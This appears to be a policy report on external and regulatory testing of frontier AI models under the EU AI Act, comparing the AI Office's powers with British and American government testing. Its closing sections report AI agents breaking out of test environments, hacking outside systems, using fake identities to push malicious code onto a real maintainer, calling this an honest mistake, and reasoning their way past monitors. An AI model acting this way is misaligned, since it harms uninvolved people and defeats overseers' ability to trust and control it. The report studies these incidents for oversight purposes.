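The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The evaluator must also be free to reach its own conclusions, and contracts and conflict-of-interest policies must protect that freedom. This definition clearly excludes a subsidiary of the developer, but it is less clear whether it excludes a small firm that earns most of its income from one developer. Unlike the DSA, the Code has no specific rules on fees, other work for the developer or how many consecutive years an evaluator can work for the same developer.

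To qualify, an evaluator needs significant expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models, and adequate information security. It must also agree to protect trade secrets if it needs access to them. The Code suggests that members of a testing team can show expertise with, for example, a relevant doctorate, three years' work in the field, or a widely used test they designed. The company must explain its choice of evaluator to the AI Office.

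The company has to give evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources. Depending on the risk and the test, these include:

- **Access:** the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its written reasoning, and internal data such as activations (the signals inside the model as it processes text) and logits (its raw scores for each possible next word).
- **Information:** the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message), relevant training data and earlier test results.
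- **Time:** enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example that suits most risks and methods.
- **Other resources:** enough computing power for long and repeated tests, and engineering support to fix bugs that might make the model look less capable than it is.

The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their permission. Otherwise it could learn the test questions and train its next model to answer them.

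The evaluators' findings do not bind the company. It must include any available reports from them in its Model Report, subject to confidentiality terms, and describe whether and how the reports influenced its decision to release the model. The public may see only a summary, whereas a platform must publish its DSA audit report with limited redactions.

### Two hypothetical releases

Suppose a developer wants to replace model A with model B. A solves 40% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark, and B solves 58%. This gain is too large to count as minor, so the developer cannot use the similarity exception for cyberattacks and must look for outside evaluators.

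Both models score 71% on a biology benchmark, but equal scores meet only one of the conditions. If B can also work unsupervised for much longer than A, the developer knows of a difference that might increase the biological risk, and it may need outside tests for that risk too. If B had solved 41% of the hacking tasks instead of 58%, the developer could probably have treated the gain as minor. For a score between 41% and 58%, the developer would have to judge whether the gain was minor, and it would have an interest in the answer.

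Suppose the evaluators find that B can complete an attack it failed to complete in the developer's own tests. The developer may still release B, but only if it concludes that the risk is acceptable, for instance because its safeguards reliably block such attacks. It must give the AI Office a detailed justification.

In a different case, a developer issues a public call for external evaluators to test whether its model could manipulate people on a large scale. Nobody qualified responds in the 20 business days the call is open, so the developer runs a trial itself. Its safety policy allows release only if talking to the model shifts people's opinions by less than 10 percentage points more than reading a leaflet does. The trial finds a difference of 7 points.

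The developer normally adds a safety margin of 2 points, which brings the figure to 9. If it adds another 2 points because no outsider checked the result, the total is 11 and it has to strengthen its safeguards or limit the release. If it adds only half a point, the total is 9.5 and it can go ahead. The Code requires an appropriate safety margin but doesn't specify its size, so the outcome depends on the margin the developer chooses.

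The Code also does not specify what the public call must offer. Low pay or a short deadline might put off qualified evaluators, and the developer could then claim it had searched and found nobody. The AI Office could reject that claim, but it would have to look at the terms of the call as well as how long it was open.

### How the requirement changed

The experts published three drafts before the final Code. According to The Decoder, the first draft would have required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", with the AI Office and outside evaluators as possible testers.

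The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have required a company to use external evaluators only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. Even then, the company could have relied on its own assessment if it searched in good faith for an evaluator and found none.

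The drafters said they were responding both to groups that wanted stricter outside testing and to groups that wanted it to be entirely voluntary. Developers argued that few evaluators existed, that the work would be burdensome, and that outside evaluation might become a system of official approval before release. The drafters therefore made clear that developers could disagree with an evaluator and would not have to submit the results before release.

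The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) moved back towards a general duty, calling for independent risk assessments, including model evaluations, unless a model was "sufficiently safe". The human rights organisation WITNESS (2025) objected that companies could still avoid outside assessment if they had internal expertise or their models were similar to safe ones. Küsters wrote in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, for the think tank Centre for European Policy, that the role of external evaluations remained unclear.

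Industry groups thought the draft code went too far. The lobby group CCIA called external risk assessments burdensome, and DOT Europe, which lobbies for internet companies, complained that the AI Act itself did not require them (Kroet, 2025, *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*).

On the other side, *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) argued that companies should be exempt from external evaluation only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. It compared a company that relies on internal tests to a student who writes and grades their own exam.

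The final Code partly satisfied each side. It doesn't exempt companies with enough internal expertise, and its example of a 20-day search matches the length Soder and Oueslati proposed. A developer also can't use a rival's model as its reference unless it has detailed inside knowledge of that model. But the Code kept the similarity exception that Soder and Oueslati wanted to exclude, and it narrowed the external review from whole risk assessments in the third draft to only model evaluations in Appendix 3.5. No outsider has to check how the company estimated the risk from the test results, or whether it was right to accept that risk.

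The second draft also came closer to a real audit by encouraging companies to have outsiders assess their safety policies as a whole. One of its suggested performance indicators was an external auditor's finding that a company had followed its policy or that the policy was good enough. The drafters dropped all performance indicators in the third draft. Under the final Code, the company assesses both points itself at least once a year, with outside assurance only "as appropriate".

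### The case against a rigid mandate

An industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, makes the most detailed case for flexibility. It argues that few experts can assess systemic risks in models, that the science of testing is young, and that nobody has well-supported criteria for judging whether an external test is valid. The paper also warns that companies required to hire external evaluators might use limited safety resources on tests that reveal little, and that requiring formal qualifications could exclude good testers with unusual backgrounds.

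The platform audits give this argument some support. Soder and Oueslati cite the DSA as a precedent because the EU required outside audits of platforms when that field was also new. The requirement created a market for audits within a few years, but the audits were weak on systemic risk. A strict rule for AI models could similarly produce many weak tests.

However, immature methods are a problem for internal tests too. A developer's staff may know the model better, but they rely on much the same science as outsiders and work for a company that wants to release the model. Weak methods are a reason to be cautious about any result. The shortage of evaluators is a better argument for an exception, and the Code already has one for developers that search for an external evaluator and fail to find one.

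Security is a more serious difficulty. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that an evaluator who retrains a model or studies its safety filters may learn how to get past them. Criminals could use that knowledge if it leaked. Some internal data can reveal trade secrets such as the model's size. An evaluator that works for several developers might also unintentionally pass know-how between them.

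Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks. Evaluators can test the model on the company's premises or through a controlled connection that keeps the model on the company's servers. The company can record what they do and close their accounts afterwards. But these precautions take staff time, and some tools for examining a model without exposing its secrets are still too slow for large-scale use.

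Another industry paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, called for the Code to recognise alternatives such as outside research and bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws after release. These can supplement earlier testing but are a poor replacement for it. If a company lets people download a dangerous model, it cannot recall the copies once someone reports the problem.

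Release schedules also constrain external evaluation. A company that started a 20-day search for evaluators when its model was ready, and then allowed 20 business days for testing, would delay the release by about eight weeks. It can shorten the delay by searching earlier, as expected under the Code. But developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so evaluators who start a month ahead may test something noticeably different from the final product. One solution is to let evaluators prepare on an early version and repeat the most important tests on the final one.

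The similarity exception also makes more sense when evaluators are scarce. Without it, they would have to spend time on minor updates when they could be testing the most capable new models. It would be safer, though, if companies had to compare each model with the last one outsiders tested.

### Levels of access

The Code leaves open how much access is adequate. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, each of which includes everything in the level below.

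| Level | Access to the model | Information | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions, read the answers and reasoning, and test versions without safeguards | System prompt, topics in the training data, details of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also retrain the model on chosen data and see the probabilities of its answers | Also the methods behind internal tests and the settings of the deployed model | Large gains in capability |
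| AL3 | Also examine and change the model's internal workings | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | Exceptional gains, or releases that depend on the results |

Deeper access helps because an evaluator who can only ask questions may never see a dangerous answer that the model rarely gives. An evaluator who knows the exact wording of such an answer can use the model's probabilities to calculate how likely the model is to produce it. Retraining can also bring out abilities that a model has learned not to show.

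More information from developers helps evaluators interpret their findings. Before METR, an American nonprofit, published its evaluation of GPT-5, OpenAI confirmed that the findings did not contradict its own results. This was useful, but METR could have checked more with the full internal reports. Transcripts of internal tests can also help evaluators tell whether a model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested.

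Charnock and colleagues link the three levels to the Code's definition of "appropriate", which covers best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. They treat AL1 as the minimum but acknowledge that best practice may not be enough to comply. The chapter's preamble suggests a higher standard for risky models, since it says companies will often need to use at least the state of the art unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. On that reading, a model with a large gain in capability would normally need AL2, which Charnock and colleagues consider clearly within developers' reach.

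They also treat 20 business days as a requirement, although the Code gives it only as an example. Rerunning an existing test might reasonably take less time, and designing a new trial with human participants could take much more.

### What evaluators of recent models received

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, compared outside testing of eight companies' 2025 models with the Code's requirements. It relied partly on companies' survey answers. Four of the eight had signed the safety and security chapter.

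| Model | Outside evaluators | Longest access | Deepest access reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | About a week or less | Early versions of the model |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Nine organisations, including METR and SecureBio | Two to three weeks | Version without safety training or filters |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Not named | Three to five weeks | Questions and answers, with filters off |
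| Grok 4 (xAI) | Not named | More than five weeks | Version without safety training or filters |

The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from Charnock and colleagues. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had less than the 20 business days the Code gives as an example, and it is unclear whether evaluators of Gemini 2.5 Pro had that long. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outsiders more than 20 days, which conflicts with xAI's answer. xAI did not name its evaluators, so outsiders cannot check its answer with them.

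A short test does not prove that a company broke the Code, because the time needed depends on the risk and the method. The version of Gemini in the comparison also dates from May 2025, before the Code existed. Still, a week leaves little time to design a new test or repeat one that went wrong. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models and may now give evaluators different terms.

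None of the four reported giving evaluators the full access to these models' internal workings that AL3 requires. Charnock and colleagues found no case in which outside evaluators had such access to a closed model. Companies have offered parts of AL2 at various times. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers details of their safeguards to help the testers find weaknesses.

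OpenAI gave its external evaluators early versions of GPT-5 as well as candidates for the final release, which reduces the problem of testing a model that is still changing. But the external safety tests finished only after many of its staff had begun using the model. Tests at that stage can still protect the public, but they come late for risks inside the company, such as a model sabotaging research.

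The companies also kept considerable control over what the public learned. Anthropic could review evaluators' reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ask for redactions before publication. Evaluators needed OpenAI's approval to publish anything based on pre-release testing, although METR did publish a full report. Google DeepMind let its evaluators choose their methods, but its own staff rated how serious the findings were and wrote the reports, which made the evaluations less independent.

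The second draft would have guaranteed that evaluators could report their results independently and protected them from retaliation. The final Code spells out such protections mainly for evaluators who test a model after release. A company may not delay or block their publications for more than 30 business days unless the case is exceptional, for example because publishing a finding would itself increase the risk.

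The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing for the models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, none of which is on the Commission's list of signatories. Z.ai, a Chinese developer also not on the list, reported tests by an institute under China's industry ministry. Developers can therefore use outside evaluators without signing the Code, but if a non-signatory does not use them, the AI Office has no commitment under the Code to enforce.

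For companies that signed the code, the AI Office should now be able to learn much more than the public can. The Model Report must describe the access and resources that outside evaluators received, unless the company arranges for the evaluators to tell the AI Office directly. Direct reporting is more reliable, because an evaluator can say that a week was too short even if the company thinks it was enough.

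## The AI Office's own power to test models

When a developer's Model Report leaves doubts about a model, the AI Office can test the model itself. It gained this power on 2 August 2026, along with its other enforcement powers over general-purpose AI. The developer neither hires the testers nor decides what they test.

### When the AI Office may test a model

The European Commission's *Article 92*, the text of the provision as of July 2026, gives two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office may evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the AI Act, but only if the information the Office gathered under Article 91, which lets it request documents, is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate those risks, even if it suspects no breach and has not requested documents. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which represents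 the member states, but it does not need the Board's approval.

Article 92 lets the AI Office investigate risks "in particular" after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of outside experts that advises the Office. The words "in particular" suggest that the Office can also investigate without an alert. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a simple majority of the panel must approve an alert, which must give the reasons and relevant facts.

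To test the model, the Commission sends the provider a request for access that states its purpose, reasons and deadline. Before making the request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. A provider that refuses access can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

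Suppose a developer reports that outside evaluators spent four days with its new model and found no serious hacking ability. The AI Office asks for the test transcripts but receives a two-page summary. It could then consult the Board, demand access and repeat the tests over several weeks. If the model proved capable of large attacks, the AI Office could require stronger safeguards under Article 93 or, in an extreme case, restrict or recall the model. The Commission could also accept commitments from the developer and make them binding. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this procedure to settlements in EU competition law.

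### What the developer must hand over

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It has applied since 10 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Under Article 2 of the regulation, the Commission's decision must specify the technical means of access, the components it covers and the deadline.

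That access may include the source code, the servers that run the model, and the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. Testers may also inspect and change the system's state while they interact with the model. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. This access is at least as deep as AL3, the deepest level that Charnock and colleagues proposed.

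The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so a developer could object if the Commission demanded the weights just to run a multiple-choice test. But the developer may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The decision can set a minimum speed and capacity. This matters for tests that run a model on long tasks thousands of times, which would be impractical if the developer allowed only a few questions an hour.

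The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that could record what the testers do, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Like the Code's similar protection for hired evaluators, this keeps the developer from learning the test questions. It also makes it harder for the developer to identify the regulator's accounts and treat them differently.

However, switching off logs makes it harder for a company to detect theft. If someone leaked a model's weights during an unlogged evaluation, the developer might never find out whether the leak came from the testers. The regulation requires appointed experts to maintain security protocols throughout their work, which reduces the risk of a leak. The Commission could reduce it further by testing on the developer's servers whenever it does not need its own copy of the weights.

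Article 5 of the regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers. The Commission must also have made a prima facie (preliminary) finding that the developer infringed the Act, so an alarming test result is not enough by itself. If a developer had met all its obligations but its model still proved dangerous, the AI Office would have to use its slower powers under Article 93.

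A request for access also restarts the five-year period in which the Commission can fine a developer for the conduct under investigation, up to a total of ten years. The developer has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it. Neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation. The public could therefore learn less from the AI Office's tests than from a platform's published DSA audit.

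### Who may do the testing

The AI Office can test models with its own staff, or the Commission can appoint independent experts in one of three ways. It can issue an open call and keep a standing list of suitable applicants, then appoint from that list without another selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire experts through the EU's ordinary procurement procedures.

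A developer can object to an expert's appointment, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. A developer therefore has almost no means of removing an expert it dislikes, whereas X could replace FTI after a critical audit.

Article 3 of the regulation lists what the Commission must consider when it judges an expert's independence. The list includes shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and earlier appointments by the Commission. It also includes the expert's contracts over at least the previous 12 months with the developer whose model the expert would test and with any other provider.

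The DSA's 12-month rule for platform auditors covers only work for the audited platform, so the AI rule covers more of an expert's business. The AI rule is also less strict, because the Commission only has to take an expert's contracts into account, while the DSA bans related services outright. An AI expert must stay independent until the appointment ends but may work for the developer soon afterwards.

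A strict ban would be hard to apply because many of the most experienced evaluators learned their skills by testing models for developers. METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research have all done this work. If the Commission excluded everyone with a recent contract, it might have to rely on academics who understand the science but have never tested an unreleased model.

If it ignored such contracts, it would bring back part of the problem that public appointment is meant to solve. Suppose an evaluation company earns €2 million a year from developers and the Commission offers it €300,000 to test one of their models. The developer can't dismiss the company from that job but can stop hiring it for others, so the company could lose more from an unwelcome finding than the Commission pays it. Work for a rival developer creates a different problem. The company might be too harsh on its client's competitor,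 or too lenient because it wants the whole industry to see it as easy to work with.

The Commission does not seem to automatically exclude people for doing work for developers. The scientific panel includes Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, although panel members must meet the same independence criteria as appointed experts. SecureBio also has a contract to develop biological tests for the AI Office. The AI Office could use such evaluators safely by letting them design tests for all developers' models but having someone else run the tests on models from the evaluators' own clients.

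The AI Office is working on a separate standard for evaluators whom developers hire under the Code. In June 2026, it invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified these evaluators should be. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) explicitly leaves out experts appointed under Article 92. Many organisations could do both kinds of work, so they may have to satisfy two different tests of independence.

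### Staff, money and outside advice

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The figures come from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, who told a member of the European Parliament that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026) gave a lower figure of 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, just before the new powers took effect.

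Either number is small for the job. Suppose ten people worked full-time on testing, in two teams of five, and each evaluation took three months. The AI Office could then complete eight evaluations a year, which might not cover every major release by the leading developers. The safety unit also has to read Model Reports, follow up on incidents and deal with companies that have not signed the Code. Christoph considers the AI Office significantly under-resourced and cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended that it have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose AI by 2030.

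The AI Office has taken a long time to recruit senior experts. It had no head of AI safety from its creation in June 2024 until December 2025, according to Bertuzzi's (2025) *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. At that point it still lacked a lead scientific adviser, a job that Euronews (2025) had described seven months earlier as focusing particularly on testing and evaluating general-purpose models. The post went to Oxford professor Alessandro Abate around the time enforcement began, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*.

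The AI Office is buying in some of the skills it lacks. It put out a €9.08 million tender for technical help in assessing model risks. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* links the tender directly to the powers in Articles 92 and 93. Five of the tender's six parts cover specific risks. An online post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, lists €2 million for cyberattacks, €1.8 million each for loss of control and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and €1.2 million for manipulation. The whole tender is about a fifth of what the Commission spent in 2025 on the platform supervision that the DSA fee covers.

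FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear part. It will supply descriptions of how an attack might happen, benchmarks for those scenarios, and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. The other members include SecureBio, SaferAI and GovAI, and SecureBio already had a similar contract with the American government's testing centre (SecureBio, 2026). Ready-made tests should save the AI Office time when it evaluates a particular model, though someone still has to adapt them as models improve.

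The scientific panel adds expertise but few working hours. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). According to the panel's page, which the Commission updated in November, members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, and most work in academia. They include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped draft the Code's safety chapter. No more than three members may come from any one country, which spreads the seats across Europe but could exclude good candidates from countries with many specialists.

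### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the first tool of choice and says the formal powers are for use if these dialogues are not sufficient. The AI Office held such talks with developers for a year before August 2026.

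The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports more than 30 recipients. Virkkunen has since said that the requests cover security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The answers on external evaluation could show how often companies rely on the Code's exceptions.

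The first serious cases came from accidents during the developers' own tests. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The Commission apparently had no warning of the OpenAI incident before the company disclosed it. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

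In September, a Commission spokesman responded that the EU could evaluate, restrict or even recall models, as KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control over models.

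In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So the Commission had not yet used Article 92 against either company, and there appear to be no public reports of an access request to any other developer.

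That is not necessarily a failure after four months. The Commission usually has to ask for information before it can demand access on compliance grounds, and its first DSA proceedings against X took almost two years to result in a fine. But the OpenAI case seems well suited to an Article 92 evaluation, because OpenAI's account of why its models attacked Hugging Face depends on tests that only its staff can repeat unless the AI Office obtains access.

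The AI Act's exemption for research activities may limit this power. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the cases as raising the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Some lawyers think the exemption puts these incidents outside the AI Office's authority, but people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office might have to wait for a model's release before testing it, although a model that hacks other companies can do harm well before then. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) notes that Google disclosed a similar incident in September, so the question is likely to come up again.

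### Testing by the regulator instead of private audits

The AI Office's biggest advantage over a private auditor is that developers don't pay it, so they can't punish a critical finding by hiring someone else. Some platform auditors gave no conclusion because the Commission was investigating. The AI Office would have no reason to do the same, since any such investigation would be its own.

The AI Office can also enforce its requests. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its turnover for responding late, whereas FTI could not force X to hand over missing documents. For a large company, such a fine is likely to cost more than cooperating.

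Another advantage is that the AI Office can choose what to test. A yearly audit gives every company much the same attention, even those that pose little danger, while the AI Office can concentrate on one risk in one model. It can run the same secret test on models from several developers, so the results are easier to compare. It also has good ways to find targets. Mätzler mentions a tool for whistleblowers, a complaint form and a channel for companies that build products on other companies' models. An employee's tip about a suspicious test result could lead the AI Office directly to the problem.

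The platform cases give this argument some support, because in both the regulator's own work was more useful than the audit. The Commission established breaches at X that FTI had missed, and it fined AliExpress over duties on which the company's auditor had reached no conclusion.

But the same cases took years, and the Commission had far more staff for them. The DSA fee paid for about 138 full-time staff in 2025, compared with about 40 in the AI safety unit. The AI Office competes for evaluators with developers and with the government institutes in Britain and the United States. It can hire contractors, but the best of them often work for developers too, which again raises the question of whether they are independent.

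The AI Office faces political pressure rather than commercial pressure. It promotes European AI as well as supervising it, and Abate's job covers both innovation and the assessment of models. A harsh finding about Mistral AI would hurt a company that many European politicians want to succeed, while a recall of an American model could start a trade dispute. The AI Office might also hesitate to publicise a danger it had missed during a year of compliance dialogues. There is no evidence that any of this has affected its decisions so far, but four months of requests for information are too little to judge by.

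Article 92 also sets no schedule for testing by the AI Office, so a developer could go for years without an evaluation if its paperwork looked good. An audit takes place every year whether or not anyone suspects a problem, and it covers duties that rarely make the news. Access to a model also would not show whether the developer had followed its own procedures. The AI Office could learn that only from documents and interviews.

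The EU uses both approaches for platforms, which face a yearly audit as well as direct checks by the Commission. Under Article 69 of the DSA, Commission staff can inspect a platform's premises, copy records, question employees and demand explanations of algorithms. Article 72 lets the Commission monitor compliance by ordering access to databases and algorithms, and it can appoint outside experts and auditors to help.

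| Power | DSA, for very large platforms | AI Act, for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly independent audit | Yes (Article 37) | No |
| Requests for information | Yes (Article 67) | Yes (Article 91) |
| Inspection of premises | Yes (Article 69) | No comparable provision |
| Access to technical systems | Databases and algorithms (Articles 69 and 72) | The model, including its weights (Article 92) |
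| Outside experts appointed by the Commission | Yes (Article 72) | Yes (Article 92) |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |

The AI Office can probably examine a model more closely than the Commission can examine a recommender system, because the 2026 regulation spells out access to weights and control over logging. Its powers are weaker when the evidence is in a developer's offices or its employees' memories. A developer could answer a request for documents incompletely, and the AI Office would have no general right to visit its offices to look for the rest.

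Experience with platforms suggests that the Commission's powers and the audits could be more useful together than separately, but the Commission has visibly done little to combine them. For AI, Article 92 would allow re-checks like those in Gujarat. If the AI Office repeated a fraction of the tests that developers and their hired evaluators report, each evaluator would know that someone might check its work. To repeat tests on compliance grounds, the AI Office would first have to show that the developer's information was insufficient, but for a model with systemic risk it could use its power to investigate those risks. Eight evaluations a year would be too few to test every model, but they might be enough to make careless or lenient testing risky.

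## Government testing of models in Britain and the United States

The British and American governments also test AI models. Their testers depend largely on developers' consent, whereas the AI Office can fine a developer that refuses access. Both governments have been testing for longer than the AI Office, so their record is better evidence of what government testers can find.

### How Britain's institute gets access

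The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a regulator. On its blog, AISI describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and in May 2026 it began working with Microsoft on tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards. A developer can refuse to take part. If a model does badly, AISI can warn the developer, advise ministers and publish its findings, but it cannot fine the company or stop the release.

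Companies that cooperate have given AISI deep access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that by September 2025 it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, configurations that the public never saw, and internal security information. AISI can also test models with the developer's cyber classifiers switched off. Testing without these filters, which block dangerous hacking requests, shows the most that a model can do.

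AISI can test a model without permission if the developer lets anyone download it. It found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The models AISI can test most freely are therefore somewhat behind the most capable ones.

AISI's tests cover hacking, chemistry and biology, persuasion, and the strength of safeguards. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. AISI also tests whether models would sabotage AI safety research. It tested early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 before their release, checking whether they started sabotage unprompted and whether they continued sabotage already under way.

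According to Ticong, findings from the earlier British and American tests informed changes to Anthropic's defences. Cases from 2026 in which AISI's results delayed a release or strengthened a product's filters are harder to find, although companies may make such changes without announcing them. In the clearest response that year, Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring after incidents in both AISI's testing and its own.

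### The July 2026 test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine exercise in which an AI agent had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times in total across seven models. The cyber classifiers were off, and the agents had access to the open internet so that they could download tools.

In the most serious run, Claude Mythos 5 failed to solve the task by permitted means. It then submitted a malicious change to a real software project on the code-sharing site GitHub and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model had not properly checked whether the project was connected to the exercise. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the model called the problem an honest mistake and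 tried to add the code again. The maintainer never approved it.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI's mistakes contributed to the misconduct. In some runs, the instructions prohibited access to the part of the network needed for the solution, which made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with these instructions. But AISI found similar misconduct in runs where the model had everything it needed. AISI also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed this instruction.

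### Conduct that documents would not show

An auditor who read Anthropic's safety policy and a summary of its test results would probably not have predicted this misconduct. It emerged over a long, difficult task, and AISI itself did not expect it to be so severe.

In October, AISI (2026) published an investigation of the model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as intended and stays within the limits it has been given. The technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes how AISI's researchers replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection.

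During a long task, an agent periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

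With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in all 25 runs that included all 16 statements. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. An auditor who only questioned the model about its conduct would have received reassuring answers.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", accepting poor arguments that let it finish the task. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI agent planted for the exercise, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers identified 15 types of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that training rewarded this kind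 of reasoning when it helped complete tasks, but they had no access to the details of Anthropic's training.

Such reasoning can also defeat a company's internal checks. Anthropic concluded that one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed an attack by Mythos 5 in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning made the attack look legitimate. An auditor checking whether staff had followed up every alert would then have found nothing wrong.

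Complete records are far more useful to outsiders than summaries or alerts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found cases of Claude models breaking into real systems during its own evaluations. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Preparing for an outside review by METR helped expose a fourth, from January 2026. It came to light only in August, after staff gathering transcripts for METR noticed that the first search had missed some.

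### The risk to third parties

The maintainer never agreed to take part in AISI's test. AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The misconduct began on 25 July, but nobody had built a system to watch the agents while they worked, and AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff stopped the runs within an hour.

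Access to the open internet also weakened the experiment. One agent left public messages on GitHub for other agents attempting the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. AISI had meant to measure independent attempts, but some influenced one another.

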